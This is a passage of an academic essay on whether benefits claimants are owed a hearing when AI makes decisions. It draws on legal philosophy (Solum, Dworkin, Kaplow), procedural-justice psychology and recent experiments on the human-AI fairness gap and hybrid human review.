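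Ronald Dworkin distinguished the bare harm of a punishment, such as lost money or liberty, from the moral harm of being punished unjustly, which a person can suffer without knowing it. On this view, someone wrongly labelled a fraud has a stronger claim to safeguards than the lost money alone would justify. But Dworkin did not see why a correct decision should cause moral harm merely because nobody consulted the person it affected. He replied to Tribe that statements about treating someone as a person are "at best conclusions of arguments, not premises".

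Solum accepts part of this criticism. He thinks dignity alone can't create a right to take part, because excluding someone insults her only if she was entitled to be there. He starts with a losing party who has good reason to believe the decision against her is wrong, and asks why she should obey it. The decision's accuracy can't be her reason, since she has grounds to doubt it. But if she had a real chance to present her side, she helped determine what the decider considered. Otherwise, she can object that nobody looked at her evidence.

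Solum derives from this a Participation Principle, which holds that everyone who will be bound by a final decision should receive notice and an equal, meaningful opportunity to present evidence and arguments. If that is not feasible, the person should have a representative. A legal system should pursue accuracy, at reasonable cost, only after meeting this requirement. Solum wrote about civil disputes, but the principle carries over to benefits fairly easily. It allows people to decline the opportunity, and allows the opportunity to come after a provisional decision. An agency could therefore let an AI make first decisions from the file, as long as claimants could have a hearing before the result became final. The AI's accuracy would not justify abolishing the hearing.

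This argument is stronger for a real AI than for a perfect one. If everyone knew that a decider never erred, nobody could be the losing party Solum has in mind, who has good reason to think the decision wrong. But an AI that decides 97 percent of 100,000 claims correctly leaves 3,000 people with wrong decisions, and the 97,000 correct decisions do not justify those errors to them.

An agency might reply that, if asked in advance, these people would have chosen the AI over a human hearing that is wrong 12 percent of the time. Solum answers that people who cared only about money would choose accuracy, while people who also wanted a reason to accept a wrong decision would insist on a say. The agency may be able to offer both by holding a hearing after the AI's provisional decision.

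Solum's argument also suits a demand that a claimant pay $8,000 better than it suits a refusal of benefits. A claimant who receives the demand can ask why she should obey it, while one who is refused has to live with the decision but has no order to obey.

Alexander would have to accept that a guilty defendant in Solum's Star Chamber has no complaint. Many people would find this hard to believe, but their reaction may be unreliable here, because they learned to distrust secret courts in a world where such courts make mistakes and hide abuses, and Solum's court could do neither. The case for hearing someone before blaming her is stronger because it depends on what she could do at the hearing, not on distrust of the court.

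Louis Kaplow, who writes on the economics of law, shares Mashaw's worry about motives. He observes that winners rarely complain that they didn't get their day in court. He proposes imagining two systems that always reach the same results, only one of which includes a hearing. The extra fee people would pay for the hearing would measure its value to them. David Rosenberg, another critic, calls the wish for an individual hearing a subjective taste and would let those who have it pay the full cost of one.

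Solum replies that willingness to pay is the wrong measure of a right, and compares taking part in a case to voting. Many people wouldn't pay $50 to vote, and one vote almost never changes an election, but a government that took their vote away would wrong them. A fee would be an especially poor test for benefits claimants, many of whom have no money to spare. Kaplow's point about winners is stronger, because it gives some reason to think complaints about procedure are mostly complaints about losing. Psychologists can test this by comparing people who got the same result, some with a say and some without.

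### A hearing that cannot change anything

School officials met Piphus and his family twice, a few days after suspending him, but they met to explain the suspension, not to find out whether he had smoked marijuana. A benefits agency could easily do the same with an AI's decisions by inviting each claimant to talk for half an hour to an official who had no power to depart from them. That might be worse than no hearing, because it would mislead claimants into thinking they could influence the decision.

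Solum agrees that such a hearing would be worthless, and compares it to Wittgenstein's wheel that turns while nothing else moves with it. This seems to be a problem for the dignitary argument. The hearing is a pretence if the claimant's words can't change the result, but if they can, the value of hearing them may just be that the result is more accurate.

Solum replies that even if a hearing must be able to change the result, its value need not come only from the changes it makes. Suppose someone asks her brother's advice before selling their late mother's house. She has to be willing to change her mind, or the question is insincere. But if she listens and then sells the house as planned, he may still be glad she asked, and he would have had reason to be hurt if she hadn't.

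By that standard, a hearing is genuine if the official would change the decision when given a good reason. An official could meet it and still uphold a hundred decisions in a row. With a fallible AI, the official would need the authority to overrule it and enough time to look into what the claimant said, and would have to avoid presuming that the AI was right. Lord Reed criticised the Parole Board for a similar presumption. When prisoners asked for a hearing after a provisional decision made from the written papers, the board treated the request as an appeal, so the prisoners had to show that the decision was wrong. An agency would make the same mistake if it required claimants to find an error in an AI's reasoning before they could speak to anyone.

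This reply doesn't fully solve the problem of a perfect decider, who already knows every relevant fact. On purely factual questions, a hearing before such a decider could only explain the result to the claimant. That may be kind and useful, but the agency should call it an explanation rather than a hearing. The hearing would be genuine only where her words could matter in some other way, as when she apologises, asks for mercy or argues for one of two lawful results.

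### Limits, waivers and queues

Mashaw saw that an argument from respect is hard to limit, because it might also seem to require a free lawyer, a panel of three judges and a second appeal. Robert Bone, a scholar of civil procedure, adds that it could require absurd things. For example, a state that sets the driving age at sixteen doesn't owe every fifteen-year-old a hearing, although the rule keeps each of them from driving.

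Bone's example is easier to answer than the general worry. Setting a driving age involves no judgment about any individual fifteen-year-old, and Solum notes that citizens take part in making general rules by voting and speaking, not through individual hearings. By the same reasoning, an agency could settle by public rule which jobs exist in the economy, as the court allowed in *Heckler*, while still hearing each claimant about what she can do.

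The general worry is more serious, but the four steps justify only a real chance to answer, not the best possible one. A claimant has that chance once she knows what the agency thinks of her case and can reply to someone who will consider her answer. Providing a lawyer or a second appeal needs a different justification, usually that it prevents mistakes. But some claimants can't use a basic hearing without help, so their minimum includes an interpreter or an adviser.

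Many claimants would also rather have the money soon than a hearing later. If an AI could pay a disability claimant correctly within a week, making her wait nine months for an official to listen would be a poor way to respect her. Solum's principle avoids this result because it gives her a right to be heard without requiring her to use it. But if she accepts a quick partial award because she can't afford to wait out the agency's own delay, the agency shouldn't conclude that she puts no value on being heard.

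The cost to other claimants, which Powell stressed in *Mathews*, is harder to avoid. Lord Reed argued in *Osborn* that hearings cost less than they appear to because they prevent expensive mistakes. That argument fails if an AI has already prevented most of the mistakes. Delay can also defeat the purpose of a hearing. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, reported in 2017 that the Parole Board's backlog had grown sharply after *Osborn*, as the board had to hold many more hearings.

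Solum's strict ranking gives too little weight to the people who lose out when staff time goes to hearings. Suppose an agency has enough staff either to hear 200 people whom a nearly perfect AI has correctly refused, or to find and correct 50 wrongful refusals by an older system. If each option is practicable on its own, Solum's ranking puts the hearings first. But the 50 people may have nothing to live on, and it is hard to see why they should wait so that the agency can show respect to others. Respect is a reason to hold a hearing, but it can't outweigh every other need for the same staff.

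An agency can reduce the conflict by choosing which claimants to offer a hearing. Suppose an AI provisionally grants 600 of 1,000 claims, refuses 350 and finds fraud in 50, and each hearing takes five hours of staff time. Hearing everyone would take 5,000 hours. If the agency offered hearings only to people it was about to refuse or accuse, and all of the accused and 40 percent of those facing refusal accepted, it would hold 190 hearings, taking 950 hours.

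### Which decisions call for a hearing

Those hours should go first to people accused of wrongdoing. The accusation may be fraud, or it may be misconduct in an unemployment case, such as sleeping on a night shift. The agency is blaming someone and may add a penalty, and she can tell it things that no file contains, even if every fact in her file is right. She should get a hearing before the finding takes effect, however accurate the AI is.

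When an agency refuses a claim because it rejects the claimant's account of her pain or her reasons for leaving a job, the dignitary argument justifies offering her a hearing, but probably not making other people wait many months for their money. The agency would rarely have to rely on respect alone. The file is most likely to lack the deciding fact in these cases, so if the AI is fallible, a hearing may also correct a mistake.

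The argument adds little to the case for a hearing when a refusal depends on arithmetic, or when a claim is granted in full on the grounds the claimant gave. Someone whose wage records are wrong needs a way to correct them, but she could do that in writing or over the phone.

The agency should therefore have offered the Michigan claimant who had lied a chance to talk before it recorded the fraud, added a penalty or took her tax refund. She could have ignored the offer. If she had come and admitted everything, she would still have owed the money, and the agency would have spent five hours on her case at the rate assumed above.

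## Psychological evidence on why being heard matters

Would that conversation have left her feeling fairly treated, even though she still owed the money? Psychologists have asked people this kind of question in courts, workplaces and laboratories, often comparing people who got similar results. Their work helps test Kaplow's suspicion that complaints about procedure are mostly complaints about losing.

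Psychological studies of procedure measure felt fairness, a person's own judgment that a procedure was fair. A claimant may feel well treated by a friendly judge who had already decided the case, or feel cheated after losing in a careful hearing. Evidence about felt fairness therefore can't settle whether an agency owes people a hearing, but it can show what people want from a hearing and whether they are worse off without one. Lohss, Rosburg and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived fairness of claimants undergoing a work disability evaluation*, cite studies in which people claiming compensation for injuries had more depression and worse pain if they felt unjustly treated. Pain might also make people feel unjustly treated, but an agency would have reason to find out whether that feeling harms claimants.

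### Control over the process and over the decision

In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker asked American students to imagine conflicts and several ways of resolving them. They left out words such as "judge" and "lawyer" so that students would not just pick the system they knew. A strong majority thought it fairest for an advocate on each side to present evidence to a neutral third party, who then decided. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of this research, reports that later researchers found the same preference in European countries where judges do more of the investigating.

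Thibaut and Walker explained the preference by distinguishing two kinds of control. People have process control if they can influence what evidence and arguments the decision-maker receives, and decision control if they can directly affect the result.

| Procedure | Process control | Decision control |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | The parties | The parties |
| Mediation | Shared with the mediator | The parties |
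| Trial with advocates | The parties | The judge |
| Investigation by an official | The official | The official |

A benefits claimant can't have decision control, because the law doesn't let her negotiate over whether she is disabled. A hearing can give her some process control. Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted process control for an instrumental reason, to improve their chances once they had given up control of the result. On this account, the warehouse worker wants to tell the judge about her afternoons because it may win her the claim. If the judge already knew about them, the worker would have little reason to want a hearing.

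The same research programme found that the procedure people thought fairest, in which each side had a representative, could give the decider a more distorted selection of the facts than when a neutral third party collected them. Thibaut and Walker later proposed that advocates suit conflicts of interest and investigators suit disputes about the truth. Most disability claims are disputes about the truth, so their proposal would favour an investigating official. MacCoun doubts that disputes divide so neatly into these two kinds. In any case, people rate an official's investigation more favourably when it gives them a chance to speak, and a disability hearing can include both the investigation and that chance.

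### What an official's manner tells people

Thibaut and Walker's findings have held up better than their explanation. The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed a different one in 1988, usually called the relational account. It holds that people depend on groups whose authorities could neglect or exploit them, so they look for signs of how those authorities regard them. They notice whether the authority is neutral and trustworthy, and whether it treats them with the politeness and respect due to a full member of the group. A hearing may still show a claimant who loses that the agency thinks her side is worth listening to.

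If this is right, people should care more about procedure when they care about the group. A survey of union members from different ethnic groups found roughly this pattern. Members who thought their supervisors' procedures were fair were generally more willing to accept the supervisors' decisions, except those who identified strongly with their own minority and weakly with American society. Thibaut and Walker's account doesn't obviously predict this exception, because a chance to influence the result should be useful to anyone.

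How fair people think a procedure is also predicts what they do when money is at stake. Lind and others studied civil cases in US federal courts in nine states, where litigants could accept an arbitrator's award or reject it and go to trial. On a standardised scale, acceptance was more strongly associated with the perceived fairness of the procedure (0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20). These are associations, and people who had already decided to accept may have remembered the hearing as fairer than it seemed at the time.

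In *An integrative framework*, Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) found across 45 studies that fair procedure typically made more difference to people who got poor results than to people who got good ones. This counts against Kaplow's suspicion. If he were right, losers who had been treated well would have been as unhappy as losers who had been treated badly.

Lind and another psychologist, Kees van den Bos, later suggested that people use procedure as a clue when they don't know whether to trust an authority. In their experiments, having a say mattered less to participants who already knew whether the authority was trustworthy, but it usually still mattered. Claimants might therefore care less about a hearing if an AI had a long public record of accuracy, but few claimants know an agency's error rate, and agencies often don't know it either.

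### Speaking after the decision is final

Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested the two accounts against each other in 1990. They gave students a work task in which the experimenter decided how much work each of them had to do, and randomly assigned the students to three conditions:

- With no voice, students had no chance to comment on the workload.
- With voice before the decision, the experimenter described a demanding workload as tentative and asked for their views. He then announced a final workload closer to what they wanted.
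- With voice after the decision, the experimenter announced the workload and said it was final, but invited comments anyway. After listening, he calmly repeated the original decision.

The students then rated how fair the procedure was and how much control they felt they had. Students who spoke before the decision gave the highest fairness ratings. Those who spoke after it gave lower ratings, but significantly higher than those of students who never spoke.

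The students thought that speaking made the procedure fairer, even though the experimenter had told them the decision was final. If people valued voice only because it may improve the result, speaking should have made no difference. The relational account can explain the finding, since an experimenter who asks for someone's opinion shows some regard for her even when he won't act on it.

However, the students who spoke too late also felt that they had more control than the silent students did. Some may have wrongly believed that they had influenced something. If so, Thibaut and Walker could still be right about why people like to speak, even though the late comments had no influence. An earlier study by Earley and Lind counts against this reading, because in its statistical analysis feelings of control did not seem to explain the effect of voice on perceived fairness. But *Revisiting the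 Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) supports it, arguing that people who have a say come to expect the result they were hoping for. People probably value a say partly for the influence they expect it to have and partly for its own sake.

It is harder to interpret why students rated the procedure as even fairer when they spoke before the decision. Their comments could influence the decision, but they also ended up with less work, and either could have raised their ratings. The stakes were also low. A student given too much work for an afternoon may be more easily consoled by a polite conversation than someone who has lost her income.

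The late-voice condition resembles a meeting between a refused claimant and an official who can't change an AI's decision. The students evidently saw some value in being heard even though they knew that nothing would change, whereas Solum thought such a hearing worthless.

### What claimants say about their own cases

Evidence from benefits systems is less controlled but closer to the warehouse worker's situation. In Switzerland, medical experts interview and examine people who claim disability benefits, and disability offices then use the experts' reports to decide the claims. Lohss and colleagues sent 538 claimants a questionnaire to complete right after their examination, before they knew the result. The 305 who replied rated the examination's fairness 5.74 out of 7 on average, and only 16 rated it below the midpoint of 4.

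The claimants agreed most strongly that the expert had treated them respectfully and taken time for them. They were much less sure that the expert knew how their complaints restricted them at work, which is close to what the expert was there to determine. Lohss and colleagues also cite research showing that Swiss experts often disagree about the same patient. An examination can therefore feel fair to nearly everyone even if its conclusion depends partly on who carried it out.

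The ratings are probably too favourable. The experts knew that claimants would rate them, and 43 percent of the claimants didn't reply. Claimants who skipped some questions were noticeably less positive than those who answered them all, which suggests that those who didn't reply may have been even less positive.

Canada's Social Security Tribunal hears appeals about unemployment, disability and pension benefits. It surveys people after the hearing but before the decision, so that winning or losing can't affect their answers, according to the tribunal's *Client surveys* (2020). In the first round, 95 percent of 179 people appealing about unemployment benefits said the tribunal member had treated them fairly, according to its *Client Satisfaction Survey Results* (2021). So did 95 percent of 40 people appealing about pensions and disability benefits, although only 73 percent of that group thought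 the tribunal had handled their appeal quickly. Some people therefore felt fairly treated by the member who heard them even though they didn't think the process was quick.

Only 49 percent of the unemployment group responded, and 95 percent of those felt fairly treated. If everyone who didn't respond had felt unfairly treated, the share for the whole group would have been about 47 percent. That is very unlikely, but it shows how far the true share could be from 95 percent. Surveying appellants before the decision also can't remove the effect of expecting to win. If having a say makes people more hopeful, as Hildreth and colleagues' work suggests, some of these appellants may have given high ratings because they expected to win cases they later lost.

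The Swiss and Canadian surveys also lack a comparison group of people whom nobody listened to. New Jersey offers a closer comparison, though not in a benefits system. In the 1980s it required people with car accident claims of up to $15,000 to attend an informal arbitration hearing unless they settled first. Officials expected this to save time, but the share of cases that ended in private settlements fell from 92 to 45 percent, and cases took longer. When researchers asked about their motives, both plaintiffs and defendants rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning or keeping costs down. People may understate how much they care about money, but the drop in settlements also suggests that these litigants valued the hearing.

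### Telephone, video and paper

Many appellants told the Social Security Tribunal of Canada that they had asked to appear in person and didn't get to, but were satisfied with a telephone or video hearing. This suggests that a remote hearing can be an acceptable substitute for a meeting, even if people value a hearing for the contact with an official.

The largest survey, Clark's (2021) *Evaluation of remote hearings during the COVID 19 pandemic*, covered 4,808 members of the public who had court or tribunal hearings in England and Wales between May and October 2020. Those who attended remotely had "an equal or better experience" than those who attended in person, according to *HMCTS*, a Legal Futures news report on the survey. They liked being at home, travelling less and having a judge who kept firm control of the discussion. The welfare advisers' news site rightsnet (2021) reported that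 people on video were more positive than people on the telephone.

The survey was not an experiment, and the people who attended in person may have had harder cases, because where judges could choose the form of hearing, the vulnerability of the people involved influenced them most. The survey also provides little evidence on how remote and in-person benefits appeals compare, because 96 percent of the social security appellants attended remotely.

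Researchers ran a field experiment on American unemployment appeals, comparing in-person hearings with two kinds of telephone hearing. They found few significant differences in how well people could share and discuss information, though in-person hearings compared favourably. People tended to prefer calls that everyone joined from a convenient place to calls in which all the parties gathered in one agency office and the official was in another.

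A convenient hearing can still weaken someone's case. Toubman, McArdle and Rogers-Tomer (1996), in *Due Process Implications of Telephone Hearings*, analysed hundreds of unemployment hearings in California and Maine and found that people at telephone hearings were less likely to present witnesses and documents than people who attended in person. Someone could be happy with a telephone hearing and not realise that a document she didn't submit would have won her case.

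Decisions on paper are harder to assess. Appellants in Britain's social security tribunal can attend in person, by telephone or by video, or let the tribunal decide from the documents. People who choose the documents may be those who least want to speak, so their satisfaction would be a poor guide to how others would feel if an agency imposed paper decisions. The Ministry of Justice's *HMCTS Reform Digital Services Evaluation* (2025) found that users of the tribunal's new online system were highly satisfied with it. The error they most often reported was that the courts service seemed to have misunderstood what they told it. In a conversation, they might have noticed the misunderstanding in time to correct it.

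### Hearings that pacify people

If people feel better after speaking even when it can't help them, an authority can use hearings to keep them quiet. MacCoun regards this as the neglected dark side of the research. In one case he describes, the lawyers had agreed on a settlement, but the injured woman's lawyer warned that she might refuse it because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, led her into an empty courtroom and sat her in the witness chair. She told her story and then accepted the settlement. MacCoun also reports that an insurance executive asked him and a colleague how to make meetings with clients more formal, so that fewer of them would contest their claims.

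The woman got to tell her story, and she could still have refused the offer. But the ceremony gave her no information about whether the settlement was good, and she needed that to decide whether to accept it.

A benefits agency could do more harm in the same way, because it relies on claimants to appeal its mistakes. Suppose it wrongly refuses 120 people, and 40 of them appeal and win. If a kind but powerless official had persuaded half of those 40 that the agency had treated them fairly, and they had not appealed, 20 more people would go without money they were entitled to. The agency's satisfaction scores would rise, and fewer of its decisions would be overturned. Kindness could plausibly have this effect. Lind and others surveyed 996 workers who had been fired or laid off, and found that how workers felt they were treated at the end was a better predictor of whether they filed a wrongful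 dismissal claim than how much money they could expect to win.

One reply is that people are not so easy to placate. When participants in an experiment had independent evidence that a defendant was innocent, they thought his conviction was unfair however fair the trial had been. A claimant who is certain that she can't work might react the same way. MacCoun is not fully convinced, because people who lose their own court cases presumably also believe they should have won, and fair procedure still affects how they feel. Another reply is that accepting what one can't change is often healthy. That applies to a claimant who was rightly refused, but one who was wrongly refused can still try to change the decision by appealing.

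MacCoun suggests checking whether people's beliefs about a procedure match what it does. An agency could ask claimants how likely they think a hearing is to change a decision, then compare their answers with the actual rate. If claimants guessed 40 percent and the true figure was 2 percent, high satisfaction would be a reason for concern.

It is also hard to say which of a claimant's wishes should count. Tyler, Yuen Huo and Lind found that people who chose a procedure in advance wanted the one most likely to get them a good result, but once they knew the result they judged the procedure by how it had treated them. A claimant might therefore choose an accurate AI over a hearing when she applies, and later resent that nobody listened to her. She might be wrong about her own interests both when she applies and afterwards.

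### Being asked and then ignored

Voice can also backfire. Psychologists use the term "frustration effect" for cases where people who have had their say end up angrier than if nobody had asked them. Hildreth and colleagues suggest that having a say makes people expect to get what they want. If so, some disappointment is inevitable. Openly ignoring people is worse. Members of the Los Angeles City Council visibly paid no attention while a strip club owner's lawyer spoke, then ruled against the owner. A California appeals court held that people were entitled to more courtesy than the council members had shown.

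The 1990 experiment is limited evidence about late voice because the experimenter listened, answered calmly, and had told the students in advance that he wouldn't change his mind. An official who typed while the claimant spoke and then read out a standard refusal might do worse than a letter would. *Procedural justice and forensic mental health*, a review of more recent work, treats voice as requiring the decision-maker to take what people say seriously. A claimant can judge this more easily if the official answers her particular points.

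### Whether fair treatment makes people obey

Some researchers claim that fair procedure also encourages people to obey the law. Tyler (2015) argues that people obey largely because they see the authorities as legitimate, and that fair procedure is central to creating that legitimacy. Most of the evidence comes from policing, but the claim would also matter to a benefits agency that wants people to report their income honestly or repay what they owe.

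Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, reply that most of this evidence is correlational. People who think the police treat them fairly do report obeying the law more, but both may come from their families, neighbourhoods and community history. If so, one respectful conversation won't change much. In a Californian survey by Tyler and Huo, acceptance of officials' decisions was fairly strongly linked to trust in the officials (0.46) and to fair treatment (0.32), but the links with a measure of actual compliance were weaker (0.12 and 0.06).

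Some experimental evidence supports the other side. In *Procedural justice theory*, Posch used a randomised trial in Scotland and several experiments with people recruited online, and concluded that fair procedure plays a central causal role in how contact with the police affects the legitimacy of the police. Online experiments like these are better at showing what people think of an authority than whether they will pay a debt to it a year later.

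A benefits agency therefore shouldn't count on hearings to recover more money. Nagin and Telep still think authorities should treat people fairly, because they believe fair treatment has social value whether or not it reduces crime.

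## How people judge decisions made by AI

In most of that research, the listener was human. If people take an official's attention as a sign that the community values them, an AI's attention might mean little to them, and a hearing before an AI would lose much of its purpose. Researchers have tested this by describing the same decision to different people and changing only who made it. People usually rate the decision as less fair when an AI made it, a difference researchers call the human–AI fairness gap. The experiments have produced conflicting evidence about its cause. A more accurate AI could eventually close the gap if doubts about accuracy cause it, but better accuracy might make little difference if the cause is something else.

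### The same story with a human judge or an AI

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, gave a representative sample of 1,710 Americans a short story in which a man named John Smith asks for something and is refused. In one version, he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera because he thinks the lens has a smudge. In another, he asks for bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In a third, he asks for a light sentence after robbing a bank and frightening a teller, who died of a heart attack.

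The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing first, and whether people could follow the reasoning. In hearings where the algorithm decided, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. When people could follow the reasoning, it was a flowchart that let John work out how much each factor had mattered.

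On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the fairness of the procedure 0.47 points lower on average when the algorithm decided. This gap did not differ significantly between the stories, whether the AI chose a prison sentence or examined a lens. A hearing raised ratings by about 0.3 points, and so did reasoning that people could follow.

Ratings differed more between the stories than between human and AI deciders. Participants rated the AI that sentenced John about 4.4 and the human arbitrator who refused his refund about 3.6. The researchers suggest that people may distrust private arbitration. Participants may also have thought that the bank robber deserved to lose and the customer didn't, in which case their ratings of the procedure partly reflected their views of the result.

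The researchers then repeated the bail story with 5,086 people. The gap was 0.58 points, about a tenth of the distance from the bottom of the scale to the top. The average ratings in this larger experiment work out as follows:

| | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| AI judge | 4.08 | 4.30 |

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia conclude that a hearing and understandable reasoning can offset the gap between AI and human ratings, but only if the AI offers more than the human does. An AI that held a hearing was still rated lower than a human who didn't. The ratings evened out only when the AI offered both a hearing and understandable reasoning, and the human offered neither. When both held hearings, the gap was at least as large as when neither did.

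How fair an AI seemed in disability claims would therefore depend on the stage at which it was used. An AI that let the warehouse worker explain herself and showed her how it reached its decision might seem about as fair as a state examiner who never meets her. But people would probably find the procedure less fair if an AI replaced the administrative law judge, who already holds a hearing.

### Doubts about accuracy and doubts about listening

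After rating fairness, participants estimated how often the decider was right. They also said whether it had considered all the relevant facts, whether it had understood John's perspective, and whether John would have felt he had a good chance to argue his case. The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the fairness gap between the AI and the judge each belief explained. If people rated the AI as less fair only because they thought it less accurate, those who believed the two were equally accurate would rate them as equally fair.

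Beliefs about accuracy explained 29 percent of the gap, beliefs about thoroughness 27 percent, doubts about whether the decider understood John 12 percent, and doubts about whether he had a voice in the decision only 2 percent. In *Fair governance with humans and machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach studied decisions about policing, school admissions and where refugees should live, and also found that beliefs about accuracy partly explained why people rated human and machine decisions differently.

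These results suggest that the gap could shrink as AI improves and people learn that it has. But the researchers estimate that if nothing changed except beliefs about accuracy, the gap would fall only from 0.59 points to about 0.42.

The estimate is also uncertain because the researchers couldn't randomly assign people's beliefs about accuracy. They described both the judge and the algorithm as highly accurate, but participants still thought the algorithm was less accurate. Participants also rated fairness before they estimated accuracy, so someone who disliked the idea of an AI judge could have given it a low fairness rating and then called it inaccurate to justify that rating.

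The small figure for voice may also be misleading. On voice, participants judged how John felt, while on accuracy they gave their own view. A participant could believe John felt heard and still think talking to a computer was a poor substitute for talking to a judge.

### Refusals with specific reasons

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, asked 4,250 people in Germany about decisions by German public authorities. Each participant read three decision letters, concerning an Afghan asylum seeker who wants to move from Cologne to Hamburg to be near his sister, a mother who wants a place for her daughter at a bilingual daycare centre within walking distance, and a business psychology graduate applying for a master's programme in psychology. Half of the participants read letters signed by an official, and the rest read letters saying that the decision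 was fully automated.

The study also varied the reasons given for the decision. In the daycare case, some letters gave only the refusal. Others added that the office had followed the applicable regulations, which doesn't explain why the mother was refused. A third version described the general criteria, such as capacity and distance. The two most specific versions applied those criteria to her. One said the centres she had chosen were full, and the other said she could have had an offer if she had considered centres farther away.

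Specific reasons raised ratings for both human and automated decisions, but more for the automated ones. On a 7-point scale, a letter that named the cause of the decision scored 1.2 points higher than a bare refusal if the decision was automated, and 0.8 points higher if an official had made it. Human decisions were rated roughly half a point or more above automated ones when the letter gave no reasons or only general ones, and about 0.2 points above them when it gave specific ones. The remaining gap could have been due to chance in the asylum and university cases, but a gap of about 0.3 points remained in the daycare case.

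An automated letter with a specific reason also rated about 0.6 points higher than a human letter with no reason. An agency whose officials send refusals without reasons could therefore make its decisions seem fairer by automating them and giving specific reasons. Ratings would rise further if the officials gave those reasons themselves.

However, people also gave higher ratings when the reasons were uninformative. The bare reference to regulations raised ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points. In the university case, when an official had signed the letter, it raised them about as much as a specific explanation did. The researchers wrote all the reasons, and participants could not check them. A language model can write a specific, fluent explanation for a wrong decision, and this experiment provides no evidence that claimants would notice.

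### A human who barely looks

Many proposals for AI in government keep a human in charge of the final decision. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement in two experiments with 7,651 participants. They judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a hybrid in which the human had the final say. In a talk on the study, Hermstrüwer (2026) said the team also varied whether the human reviewed the case thoroughly or only briefly.

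The hybrid procedure eliminated the gap, even when the review was brief. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), a smaller experiment with 264 people, also found that people rated AI judges as less fair than human judges, and hybrid decisions as about as fair as human ones. In the earlier study by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, ratings were highest when a human was closely involved in using a machine's predictions, so people sometimes notice how much the human contributes.

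The finding about brief review worries the researchers, who warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight by a human could lead the public to accept a flawed algorithm. Suppose an AI wrongly refuses 12 of every 100 eligible claimants, and a hurried official who approves almost all of its decisions catches one of those mistakes. The other 11 claimants still lose their benefits, but the public might think the procedure is as fair as one in which an official studies every file. A thorough review costs more and, on this evidence, wins no more public approval, so an agency that cared mainly about its reputation would choose the brief one.

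People may find the clinicians' reviews in Medicare's WISeR pilot reassuring however long each one takes, but automation bias makes a quick review unlikely to catch many errors.

The hybrid procedure, which included a human reviewer, closed the gap completely among White participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals. Hermstrüwer reports that Black participants rated the hybrid courts as less fair than White participants did. Langenbach (2025), using about 4,800 observations from an earlier stage of the project, reported that the gap between human and AI courts was smaller among Black participants than among White ones.

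People who trust human judges less may see less difference between a judge and an AI, and may be less reassured when a judge checks the AI's work. Both results fit this explanation, but neither proves it. Gaozhao (2023) found something similar in government services. When no official from their own group was available, people from racial minorities had no clear preference between an AI and an official from another group. An agency that looked only at average ratings could conclude that having a human sign off had reassured everyone, when some of the people it serves were unconvinced.

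### Applicants who choose between hiring systems

The experiments so far asked people to judge a decision about someone else. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers which of two hiring systems they would rather face. Each person made eight choices. The study was a conjoint experiment, meaning that the researchers varied six features of each system randomly and independently so they could estimate each feature's separate effect on the choice.

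| Change to the system | Rise in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A human decides after the AI makes suggestions, instead of the AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 10 percent | 28.5 |
| A human decides among applicants the AI lets through, instead of the AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human reviews a rejection if the applicant appeals | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
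| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body checks for bias | 6.8 |

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether people value an appeal only because it corrects mistakes. Suppose 100 qualified people apply, and appeals reverse half of the wrongful rejections. If the system wrongly rejects 10 percent of the applicants, appeals help five people, and if it wrongly rejects 30 percent, they help 15. Someone who cared only about correcting mistakes should therefore want an appeal about three times as much in the worse system.

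An appeal was worth 15.6 points on average, so this would mean roughly 8 points at the lowest error rate and 23 at the highest, a rise of nearly 16. The actual change was close to zero. A small experiment can miss a real change, so the researchers had decided in advance to treat a change of less than 5 points in either direction as negligible, and tested whether the data ruled out anything larger. The data did, and the result would also have held with a stricter limit of 3 points. If the value of correcting mistakes rises in proportion to their number, it could account for at most about a fifth of what the appeal was worth to these applicants.

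The value of the bias check, and of the option to ask for a human from the start, also stayed within 5 points. Human involvement did not pass the test, but its value fell as errors increased, when it should have risen if people valued humans for correcting errors. It was worth about 29 points when the system wrongly rejected 10 or 20 percent of qualified applicants and 24 points when it rejected 30 percent. Applicants may have found little reassurance in a human who oversaw that many mistakes, though the decline was not significant under another statistical method.

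Wang and colleagues think the results are consistent with people valuing procedure partly for its own sake. That is plausible, but people whom the system rejected correctly may also want an appeal out of self-interest rather than a concern for dignity. They may hope that a human reviewer will be more generous, or they may overestimate their qualifications. Neither reason would depend much on the error rate.

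Applicants may also have doubted that appeals work well in a system that makes many mistakes, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate suggested. Or they may have used a shortcut, counting each safeguard as a fixed advantage whatever the error rate. The error rate affected their choices as much as human involvement did, so they were certainly paying attention to it.

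Some of the experiment's limits matter particularly for benefits. A refused claimant may value an appeal more than a rejected job applicant does, because she usually can't apply elsewhere. The applicants were also stating preferences about imaginary systems, in which an appeal took no time or effort. And appeals had many errors to correct, because every system wrongly rejected at least 10 percent of qualified people. The experiment can't show whether people would still want an appeal from an AI that was wrong 1 percent of the time.

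### Whether accuracy can replace procedure

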